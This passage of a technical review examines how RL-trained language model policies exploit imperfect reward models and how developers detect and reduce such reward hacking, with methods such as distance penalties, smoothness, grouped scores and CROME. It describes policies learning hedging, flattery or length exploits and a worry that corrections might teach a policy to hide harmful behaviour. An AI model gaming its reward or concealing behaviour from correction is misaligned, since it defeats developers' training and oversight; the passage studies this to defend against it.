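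D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance measures each shift relative to the usual spread in that direction. If ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one direction and 2 in another, a shift of 1 is 10 standard deviations in the first and 0.5 in the second.

Across four language models and 15 data sets, responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were much further from the starting distribution than other responses from the same trained policies. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Euclidean and cosine distance did not clearly separate the hacked responses from the rest. An exploit can therefore seem close to ordinary responses by the distance usually used to define a Lipschitz constant, even when it is very unusual compared with them.

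The pattern did not hold reliably in a standard reward model. Its outliers were more scattered and often included responses that GPT-4 labelled normal, so a developer can't assume that every reward model's hidden states will reveal exploitation. GPT-4 also judged responses against a list of known signs, including excessive caution, answers that miss the question, and repetitive text. It may have labelled subtler exploits that the list doesn't cover as normal.

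The researchers used the distance as a penalty during reinforcement learning. They tested it on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, with GPT-4 as judge. Without the penalty, InfoRM beat a standard reward model with a KL penalty for two of the four language models and lost for the other two. With the distance penalty, it won for all four. This suggests that keeping the policy away from unusual responses gives a benefit that a better reward model alone did not. The distance penalty could also suppress unusual but good responses, although most of the responses that GPT-4 considered normal stayed close to the starting distribution.

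### Whether fresh feedback is enough

Some safety researchers doubt that reward models need much robustness. In their view, a reward model only has to be right on average about the responses the current policy produces. When the policy finds an exploit, the exploit appears in the next batch annotators see, and their labels correct the reward model before optimisation goes much further. Exploits outside the responses the current policy produces do no harm, because the finished product is the policy and developers can discard the reward model.

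On this account, weak robustness makes training more expensive because it requires more labels. Larger models have tended to learn more from each label, and developers have a commercial reason to fix a policy that visibly exploits its reward model. The argument holds only if annotators can recognise bad responses.

Researchers who consider robustness essential reply that correcting exploits could take too much human effort. Suppose exploits combine 20 features, each present or absent. Twenty corrections are enough if one per feature generalises to all combinations, but about a million are needed if every combination requires its own. With that many corrections, a reward model would save little human effort compared with grading the policy's responses directly.

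Their argument is strongest for tasks on which developers want a policy to surpass people. Reinforcement learning may then have to teach new abilities, which takes many more training steps than drawing out what the model learned from human text. A policy could find exploits faster than annotators can label them. These researchers also worry that rewarding harmful behaviour even briefly could have lasting effects, because later corrections might teach the policy to hide the behaviour rather than stop it. Sceptics doubt that such errors are dangerous and expect them mostly to make the model less useful.

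Experiments so far fit parts of both positions. In Wolf and colleagues' study, fresh labels reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, though a gold model supplied the labels instead of people. Adv-RM's longer training runs show that a more robust reward model can postpone the decline without fresh human labels, but the researchers did not compare this approach with spending the same effort on frequent labelling.

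Smoothness could be useful even if the sceptics are right, because it may allow more time between rounds of labelling. In the earlier example, with an initial error of 0.2 and L* = 1, a developer who wants to keep every overestimate below 1 can let the policy move 0.08 from the nearest labelled response if L = 9, and 0.27 if L = 2. With the smoother model, the developer would need about a third as many rounds to cover the same distance, provided that the labels from each round keep the initial error small.

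A direct test would be to train policies of several sizes against ordinary and robust reward models, collect fresh labels at regular intervals, and count the labels needed to reach a given level of true quality. If robustness reduces that number by less as policies get larger, fresh feedback is probably enough, whereas a growing reduction would strengthen the case for robust reward models. Researchers could also return the policy to an earlier checkpoint whenever annotators find an exploit, then retrain it against the corrected reward model. Comparing this policy with one corrected without going back would show whether training on mistaken rewards has lasting effects.

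## The tension with accuracy

A smoother reward model may need fewer rounds of labelling, but that helps little if it also misjudges more responses. Any limit on how much scores can differ between similar responses also limits how well the model can separate a good response from a bad one that reads almost the same. The loss of accuracy depends on how often such pairs occur, and on whether training reduces score differences that don't reflect quality without reducing those that do.

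### The smallest possible error

Take two responses to the same prompt that lie a distance d apart and differ in true reward by g. If the score is within e of the true reward on both, the two scores must differ by at least g − 2e. A score with Lipschitz constant L can differ by at most L · d, so

e ≥ (g − L · d) / 2

Suppose a correct answer deserves 3 points more than the same answer with "not" inserted, and the two are 0.1 apart. With L = 2, their scores can differ by at most 0.2, so at least one score must be off by 1.4 or more. Lowering this minimum error requires a larger L or a distance measure that places the two answers further apart, and neither more data nor a larger network can substitute for these changes.

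The reward model may still rank the two answers correctly, in which case best-of-2 selection between them would pick the right one. But with a margin of at most 0.2, it predicts that annotators will prefer the correct answer about 55% of the time, while the true rewards imply 95%. Reinforcement learning would favour the correct answer only weakly. If the starting policy writes both answers equally often and β = 0.5, the KL-penalised optimum favours the correct one by 1.5 to 1, whereas the true rewards would give about 400 to 1. Other errors can also reverse such a narrow margin. If a flattering sentence earns 0.3 undeserved points, the false answer with flattery outscores the correct answer without it.

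The floor can also create exploitable responses. If the correct answer's score is fair, the false answer's score is at least 2.8 points too high. Tamber and colleagues' searches would miss this error because they look for edits that raise the score, whereas this edit should lower the score much more than it does. Reward models also make such errors without smoothing. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model deducted only 0.15 on average for an unfounded assumption in a proof.

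The conflict disappears if L is large enough that g never exceeds L · d for any pair of labelled responses, because some function with Lipschitz constant L then matches all their true rewards exactly. A developer could therefore smooth a reward model down to the true reward's Lipschitz constant, L*, without necessarily losing accuracy. But nobody knows L*, and training may not find such a function.

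### Theorems from image classification

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict even with unlimited data. In its example, a classifier must predict a label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%. Each of d weak features is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted from 0 towards the label by a small amount η. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all d gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

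Now let an adversary shift every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06. The weak features then point to the wrong label, while the strong feature barely moves. To the classifier, such an input looks like one of the rare cases in which the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. A highly accurate classifier trusts the weak features in those cases, so the attack fools it. If its ordinary error rate is at most δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

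δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate without an attack can be at most 76% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

Reward models may similarly rely on many weak cues, such as formatting, hedging and word choice, and a policy can shift all of them together. The theorem assumes that the adversary never changes the right label, which fits preference data less well because inserting "not" does change it. The theorem's limit is also weak when labels are noisy and accuracy is low. For a reward model with 80% accuracy, the limit at p = 95% is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. At p = 75%, it would be 60%. The theorem therefore matters for reward models only if the cues that survive an attack predict preferences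 much less well than all the cues together, and there seems to be no measurement of that difference.

Experiments on images partly fit the theory. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when training examples were few, especially on handwritten digits, and lowered it when they were plentiful. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers trained on ImageNet and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. This comparison shows only a correlation, since the models differ in many ways.

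If every good response lies at least 2ρ from every bad one, a reward model can be both perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than ρ. One such model scores each response by its distance to the nearest bad response minus its distance to the nearest good one. This score is positive for all good responses and negative for all bad ones, and changing any of them by less than ρ cannot reverse its sign.

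Photographs of different animals may be separated in this way, but the answers with and without "not" are only 0.1 apart, so ρ can be at most 0.05. Near-ties, which are common in preference data, also leave no gap between good and bad responses, but they do little damage because choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses loses little true reward. The damaging pairs are those with similar text and very different quality.

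### Smooth scores and noisy labels

Noisy labels can make smoothness an advantage. Suppose annotators prefer response a to response b, but when they see rewordings a′ and b′, each 0.1 from its original, they prefer b′ to a′. To fit both choices with a margin of 1, the model needs

[r(x, a) − r(x, a′)] + [r(x, b′) − r(x, b)] ≥ 2

Each bracket is at most 0.1 · L, so L must be at least 10 for the two margins to average 1. With L = 2, they average at most 0.2, and the average training loss on the pairs is at least 0.60, compared with 0.31 at a margin of 1.

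If the rewordings kept the meaning, at least one of the choices was a mistake or a matter of taste, and the smoother model benefits from not memorising both. If one rewording introduced a factual error, both choices may be right, and the smoother model misses a real difference. The preference loss doesn't distinguish these cases, and neither does a smoothness penalty unless its distance measure reflects meaning.

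This may explain why mild smoothing sometimes improves accuracy. With few labels, or many wrong ones, a steep model learns chance patterns and errors in the data. As reliable labels accumulate, they correct these mistakes, and the limit on slope increasingly restricts how the model scores real differences in quality. The image experiments with small and large training sets fit this pattern, but they varied the amount of data, not the label noise.

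### Validation loss and benchmark accuracy

The best evidence from reward models comes from the adversarial training experiments of Tamber and colleagues. The table gives preference loss on held-out pairs and accuracy on two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and PPE, a set of human preferences.

| Reward model | Validation loss | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, ordinary | 0.184 | 65.3% | 61.3% |
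| 3B, embedding perturbation, weak | 0.177 | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| 3B, embedding perturbation, medium | 0.174 | 65.8% | 60.9% |
| 3B, embedding perturbation, strong | 0.176 | 65.0% | 60.6% |
| 3B, paraphrase matching, medium | 0.171 | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| 3B, inserted sentences, strong | 0.178 | 67.3% | 61.2% |
| 8B, ordinary | 0.157 | 70.3% | 63.4% |
| 8B, combined, medium | 0.154 | 71.4% | 64.2% |
| 8B, combined, high | 0.158 | 70.3% | 63.9% |

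Moderate training seems to help and stronger training seems to undo the gain, but for the single methods this pattern comes partly from how the settings were chosen. Tamber and colleagues defined medium strength as the setting with the lowest validation loss, then looked for weak and strong settings with losses between that minimum and the ordinary model's. The 8-billion-parameter models that combine methods are a fairer test because their settings came from the smaller model. Their losses differ from the ordinary model's by only 0.003 and 0.001, which could be chance.

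A model can have a lower loss without ranking responses better. Paraphrase matching had the lowest loss of the 3-billion-parameter models but was less accurate than the ordinary model of that size on both benchmarks. Smoothing may lower the loss by making a model less overconfident. If a model ranks 90% of pairs correctly and every margin has a size of 3, its average loss is 0.35. If all margins shrink to 2, the loss falls to 0.33 and the accuracy stays at 90%.

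The error implied by the error floor may also go undetected on ordinary validation pairs. Two independently written answers usually differ in many places, so even a smooth reward model can separate their scores. Suppose 2% of the pairs resemble the "not" example, with a true gap of 3 and a margin limited to 0.2. The limit adds about 0.42 to the expected loss on each of those pairs, but only 0.008 to the average over all pairs. A slight improvement on the other 98% would hide this increase, and accuracy would not change as long as the model still ranked the answers correctly.

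Averages can hide larger losses too. Tamber and colleagues also trained a document retriever with embedding perturbation. At the strongest setting, its average ranking score over 12 test sets rose slightly, from 57.0 to 57.3, but its score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, fell from 51.6 to 42.5. Although a retriever is not a reward model, both score text, and the example shows why developers should check accuracy by type of task.

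Heavier penalties have lowered accuracy more clearly. The paraphrase penalty in *reWordBench* lowered accuracy on unaltered responses in all four categories, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Its weight was far larger than that of Tamber and colleagues' paraphrase-matching penalty, although the two studies used different losses and score scales. Tamber and colleagues also cite earlier work in which embedding perturbation made generative language models more robust but less effective.

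The most sensitive test would use pairs of answers that differ only in a small but serious error. RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark built around subtle differences and style, was designed for this, but Tamber and colleagues did not include it. RewardHackBench's matched pairs of good and flawed answers could also be used. A developer could measure whether smoothing makes a reward model misrank more pairs, and whether it narrows the margins on the pairs the model still ranks correctly.

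### Score variance and the speed of training

A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still train a policy slowly. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, cite a hypothesis from Razin and colleagues (2025) that a useful reward model needs enough variance in its scores as well as accuracy. The reason is visible in the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number, or logit, for each possible response. A small training step of size s, without a KL penalty, changes the average true reward by about

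s · Σ π(y)² · (r(y) − r̄) · (r*(y) − r̄*)

where the sum runs over the responses, and r̄ and r̄* are the policy's average score and average true reward. If the scores hardly differ, every term is small, so the policy hardly moves.

If the policy in the "not" example writes each answer half the time, the sum is 1.125 with a margin of 3 and 0.075 with a margin of 0.2. True reward therefore rises 15 times more slowly at first with the smaller margin, even though both reward models rank the answers correctly.

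GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which compensates if smoothing shrinks all the differences equally, but not if it shrinks only an important one. If correctness changes the score by 0.2 points within a group and style changes it by 2, most of the training signal concerns style. The division can also amplify meaningless differences. If the scores of eight equally good responses differ by a few hundredths, GRPO scales those differences up until they affect training as strongly as a real gap in quality would.

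Viswanathan and colleagues therefore argue that the source of the variance matters more than its amount. The policy learns something useful when scores vary between better and worse responses, but if they vary among equally good ones, it learns to pursue whatever irrelevant feature the scores reflect.

### Different scores for equally good answers

Viswanathan and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, propose two measures that separate these effects. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better response a outscores a worse response b by more than a tolerance ε:

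D(ε) = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε, given r*(a) > r*(b) )

Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other:

S(ε) = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given r*(a) = r*(b) )

A reward model with low specificity is called oversensitive. At ε = 0, ordinary accuracy is an average of discriminative ability and specificity, weighted by the shares of unequal and equal pairs. Most benchmarks contain almost no equal pairs, so they measure only discriminative ability. The top models agree with the labels on 94% of the original RewardBench and 84% of RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 includes a subset called Ties, which has several correct answers per prompt, but it counts for only a sixteenth of the average.

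The main example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", with six correct answers and two wrong ones. The table shows seven of these eight answers with their scores from two open reward models.

| Answer | Title won in 2019 | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 | 0.042 |
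| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won the same title as partners, but Skywork V1 scores the answers naming them 6.5 points apart. With a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 separates the correct answer from the wrong one in 10 of 12 pairs (83.3%), but gives similar scores in only 4 of 16 pairs of equally good answers (25%). The corresponding figures for ArmoRM, with a tolerance of 0.008, are 58.3% and 18.7%. Among the seven answers in the table, about 60% of the variance in Skywork V1's scores is within the correct and wrong groups rather than between them. A policy trained on these scores would learn to favor one winner, although the prompt gives no reason to.

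### A ceiling for continuous scores

Even a reward model that never misorders a pair can be oversensitive. Viswanathan and colleagues assume that true reward takes whole-number levels and that the score is a linear function of the level plus an error. The error is uniformly distributed and smaller than half the gap between adjacent levels, so the scores of different levels never overlap. With the tolerance measured as a fraction of that gap, two responses from adjacent levels give

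D(ε) = 1 − ε²/2

S(ε) = ε(2 − ε)

At zero tolerance, discriminative ability is perfect and specificity is zero. A larger tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability. Their average is highest at ε = 2/3, where discriminative ability is 78%, specificity is 89%, and the average is 5/6, or 83.3%. If there are only two levels, a threshold halfway between them turns the scores into 0 and 1, and both measures reach 100%.

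This result depends on the levels not overlapping. Viswanathan and colleagues also prove that thresholding improves the average of the two measures when the errors are normally distributed, but it then reduces ranking accuracy more. Suppose the gap between two levels is twice the standard deviation of the error. At zero tolerance, the raw score ranks 92% of unequal pairs correctly and the thresholded score only 71%, because many unequal pairs now tie. The average is 72% after thresholding, compared with at most 68% before.

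Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed difference is compared with an invented one. The average weights the two errors equally. A model that scores every response the same gets an average of 50%, which is a useful baseline.

### Grouping responses with Monte Carlo dropout

In practice, the levels and thresholds are unknown. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the reward model several times on the same response with a few randomly chosen parts of the network switched off. The spread of the resulting scores indicates how uncertain the model is. The method then works in four steps:

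1. Score each response in a group, and repeat the scoring four times with 2% dropout to estimate its standard deviation.
2. For every pair, compute the probability that the two scores differ by less than a chosen amount Δ, treating both as normally distributed.
3. Merge responses into clusters, on condition that this probability exceeds a threshold p\* for every pair within a cluster.
4. Rank the clusters by average score and use the rank as the reward.

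For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 and p\* is 0.8. If Djokovic's and Hsieh's scores each have a standard deviation of 2, the probability is 0.86 and the two answers can share a cluster. If the standard deviations are 3, it drops to 0.77 and they cannot. Under the formula, more uncertainty makes a merge less likely whenever p\* is above 0.5, which is the reverse of what one might expect from a method meant to ignore uncertain differences. Whether answers merge therefore seems to depend largely on Δ, which the researchers chose for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts.

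A fixed Δ can also merge answers that should stay separate. With negligible uncertainty, the method would put Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in one cluster and group Cabal and Farah with both wrong answers in another.

Viswanathan and colleagues rescaled the scores for each prompt and set the tolerance at 10% of their spread. On the Ties subset, grouping raised specificity for all four reward models tested but lowered discriminative ability.

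| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw → grouped | Specificity, raw → grouped | Benchmark's own score, raw → grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

The loss is small for the Skywork models but large for GRM. The benchmark's own score fell for all four, mainly because it requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one, so a single tie counts as a failure. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that a reward model can be quite oversensitive and still score well, and that performance on such benchmarks is often a poor predictor of results in policy training.

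Averaging the dropout scores without grouping them did not help, so dropout alone doesn't explain the gain in specificity. Varying the number of dropout runs between 3 and 12 didn't matter either. However, Skywork V1 averages 70.9 at the default setting in that comparison, but 74.9 in the main results.

### Reinforcement learning with grouped scores

Viswanathan and colleagues first tested grouping by planting a flaw in the reward models' training data. In most pairs, one response followed instructions and the other did not. In the remaining 10% or 20%, the responses were equally correct and the label favoured the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe".

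When 20% of the pairs were misleading, a policy trained on the raw scores hedged increasingly and followed instructions less well. Asked a riddle, it at first said the answer was most likely a casino, and by step 112 it was adding "possibly" throughout. A policy trained on grouped scores hedged only a little and kept its performance on the main task. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well when 10% of the pairs were misleading but failed badly at 20%.

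Grouping may therefore reduce an exploit that smoothing cannot. In the earlier example of a length bonus of 0.01 points per token, the score is already smooth, but the bonus still raises the scores of longer answers. If eight sampled responses differ in length by at most 300 tokens, the bonus separates them by at most 3 points. With Δ = 10, responses of equal quality would usually share a cluster, so longer answers would rarely receive a higher reward. The bonus could still move a response into a higher cluster if its other features had already put it near the boundary.

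The second experiment used real reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 60,000 prompts, half ordinary user requests and half tasks with checkable answers. The policy learned only from the reward models' scores, with GRPO and eight responses per prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues ran three random seeds at each of two KL coefficients and tested the policies on instruction following and two sets of mathematics problems. Grouping scored higher by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and never scored lower by that much. The table gives average scores on MATH, the harder of the two mathematics sets, where the starting policy scored 47.2.

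| Reward model | β = 0.01, raw → grouped | β = 0.05, raw → grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 → 49.6 | 51.9 → 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 → 47.8 | 51.6 → 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 → 45.9 | 48.5 → 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 → 38.0 | 20.8 → 45.1 |

The largest gains came where training on raw scores had pushed the policy well below its starting point. This supports the claim that grouping limits damage from a poor reward model, but not that it raises the best achievable quality. The drop from 51.6 to 33.4 with Skywork V2 would count as a loss if the three grouped runs hadn't varied so much, with a standard deviation of 28.3. In one of those runs, the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question, which also happened with raw scores.

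The method slowed training by about 13%, from 64 to 56 prompts per minute. Viswanathan and colleagues used one starting policy and one training algorithm. They acknowledge that coarser rewards could slow learning and lower a policy's peak ability.

### Equal quality and similar text

Specificity and input smoothness both require a reward model to give similar scores to two responses that differ only by a small edit that doesn't affect quality. Input smoothness also requires similar scores when a small edit does change quality, and specificity also requires them when equally good responses have very different text.

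| Pair of answers | Text | Quality | Input smoothness requires | Specificity requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Djokovic" and "Djokovc" | Similar | About equal | Similar scores | Similar scores |
| "Halep" and "Djokovic" | Different | Equal | Little | Similar scores |
| "Djokovic won" and "Djokovic did not win" | Similar | Very different | Similar scores | Nothing |
| "Djokovic" and "Sock" | Different | Very different | Little | Nothing |

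The error floor comes from the third row. A grouped score avoids this floor if the raw score separates the two answers by more than Δ. But grouped scores are not smooth, since two responses just on either side of a boundary get scores a whole level apart. Combining the two methods could reduce accuracy, because if smoothing first narrows the gap between a true and a false answer to 0.2, grouping will probably give them the same score.

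Specificity also requires a meaningful notion of equal quality. Viswanathan and colleagues assume a countable number of quality levels, with a best and a worst, because people can perceive only limited differences between responses. This assumption suits short factual answers but is less convincing for essays, where readers might see no difference between A and B or between B and C, yet still prefer A to C. Such essays do not fall into levels, and any boundary between clusters is arbitrary. A large group of annotators may also reveal differences too small for any one annotator to notice. If 55% prefer A, the two essays may differ slightly in quality, or the annotators may have different tastes.

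### Training on the causes of quality

A reward model can also learn directly which changes should affect its score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, mainly from Google DeepMind, presents CROME, a method that adds two kinds of artificial pairs to the usual preference data.

The first kind of pair teaches the reward model to be sensitive to attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. A language model lists these attributes, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred response. Scoring two such similar answers differently limits how smooth the reward model can be. If the two versions lie 0.1 apart, a reward margin of 1 requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 10.

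The other kind teaches indifference. CROME takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so the label is a tie, even if one is longer or better written. With m as the difference between their scores, the loss on a tie is

−½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The developers do not have to name the irrelevant features in advance. But a model could learn to ignore length when an answer is off topic and still reward it when the answer is relevant.

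The training data came from UltraFeedback, a public set of preference data, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the variants. Artificial pairs were kept only if an ordinary reward model ranked them wrongly or with low confidence. The table compares the RewardBench accuracy of models that score one response at a time. RRM is an earlier method that adds unrelated responses to the training data.

| Base model and category | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
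|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, difficult chat | 46.3% | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 68.0% | 72.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, average | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, difficult chat | 38.3% | 49.3% | 53.6% |
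| Gemma-2-2B, safety | 50.2% | 50.1% | 60.0% |

CROME has the highest average accuracy for every base model, so robustness need not lower overall accuracy. Its largest gains over RRM are mostly in safety. It is less accurate than RRM on difficult chat for the two larger models, and slightly less accurate than the ordinary model on easy chat for all three.

Robustness to rewriting also improved. When a less capable open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, wrote the variants for a version that compares two responses directly, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 60.0% to 67.9% on the researchers' reproduction of *reWordBench*.

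Sensitivity pairs alone did worse than any combination with tied pairs. Ties between answers paired with unrelated questions gave the best accuracy on RewardBench. On *reWordBench*, the best ties came from rewriting a rejected answer to match the preferred one's content while keeping its own style. The researchers are wary of using plain paraphrases as ties because they can accidentally change the content and don't vary style in all the ways real responses do.

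The paper also proves, for an idealised model, that the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of true causes of quality and only weakly on the number of irrelevant features. The proof assumes that changing a cause of quality doesn't alter the irrelevant features. The paper acknowledges that real rewrites often break this assumption, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer.

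CROME was tested only lightly for exploitation. A 9-billion-parameter policy generated n responses per prompt, up to 32, each reward model chose the best, and GPT-4 compared the choices. CROME's choice beat the ordinary reward model's in 28% of comparisons and lost in 14% at n = 4, and won 45% and lost 22% at n = 32, with the rest tied. CROME therefore won about two thirds of the decided comparisons at both sizes. If its main benefit were resistance to exploits that appear under stronger selection, that share should have grown with n. However, best-of-32, at 2.5 nats, may be too weak to bring out many such exploits, and the main experiments did not include reinforcement learning against CROME's scores.
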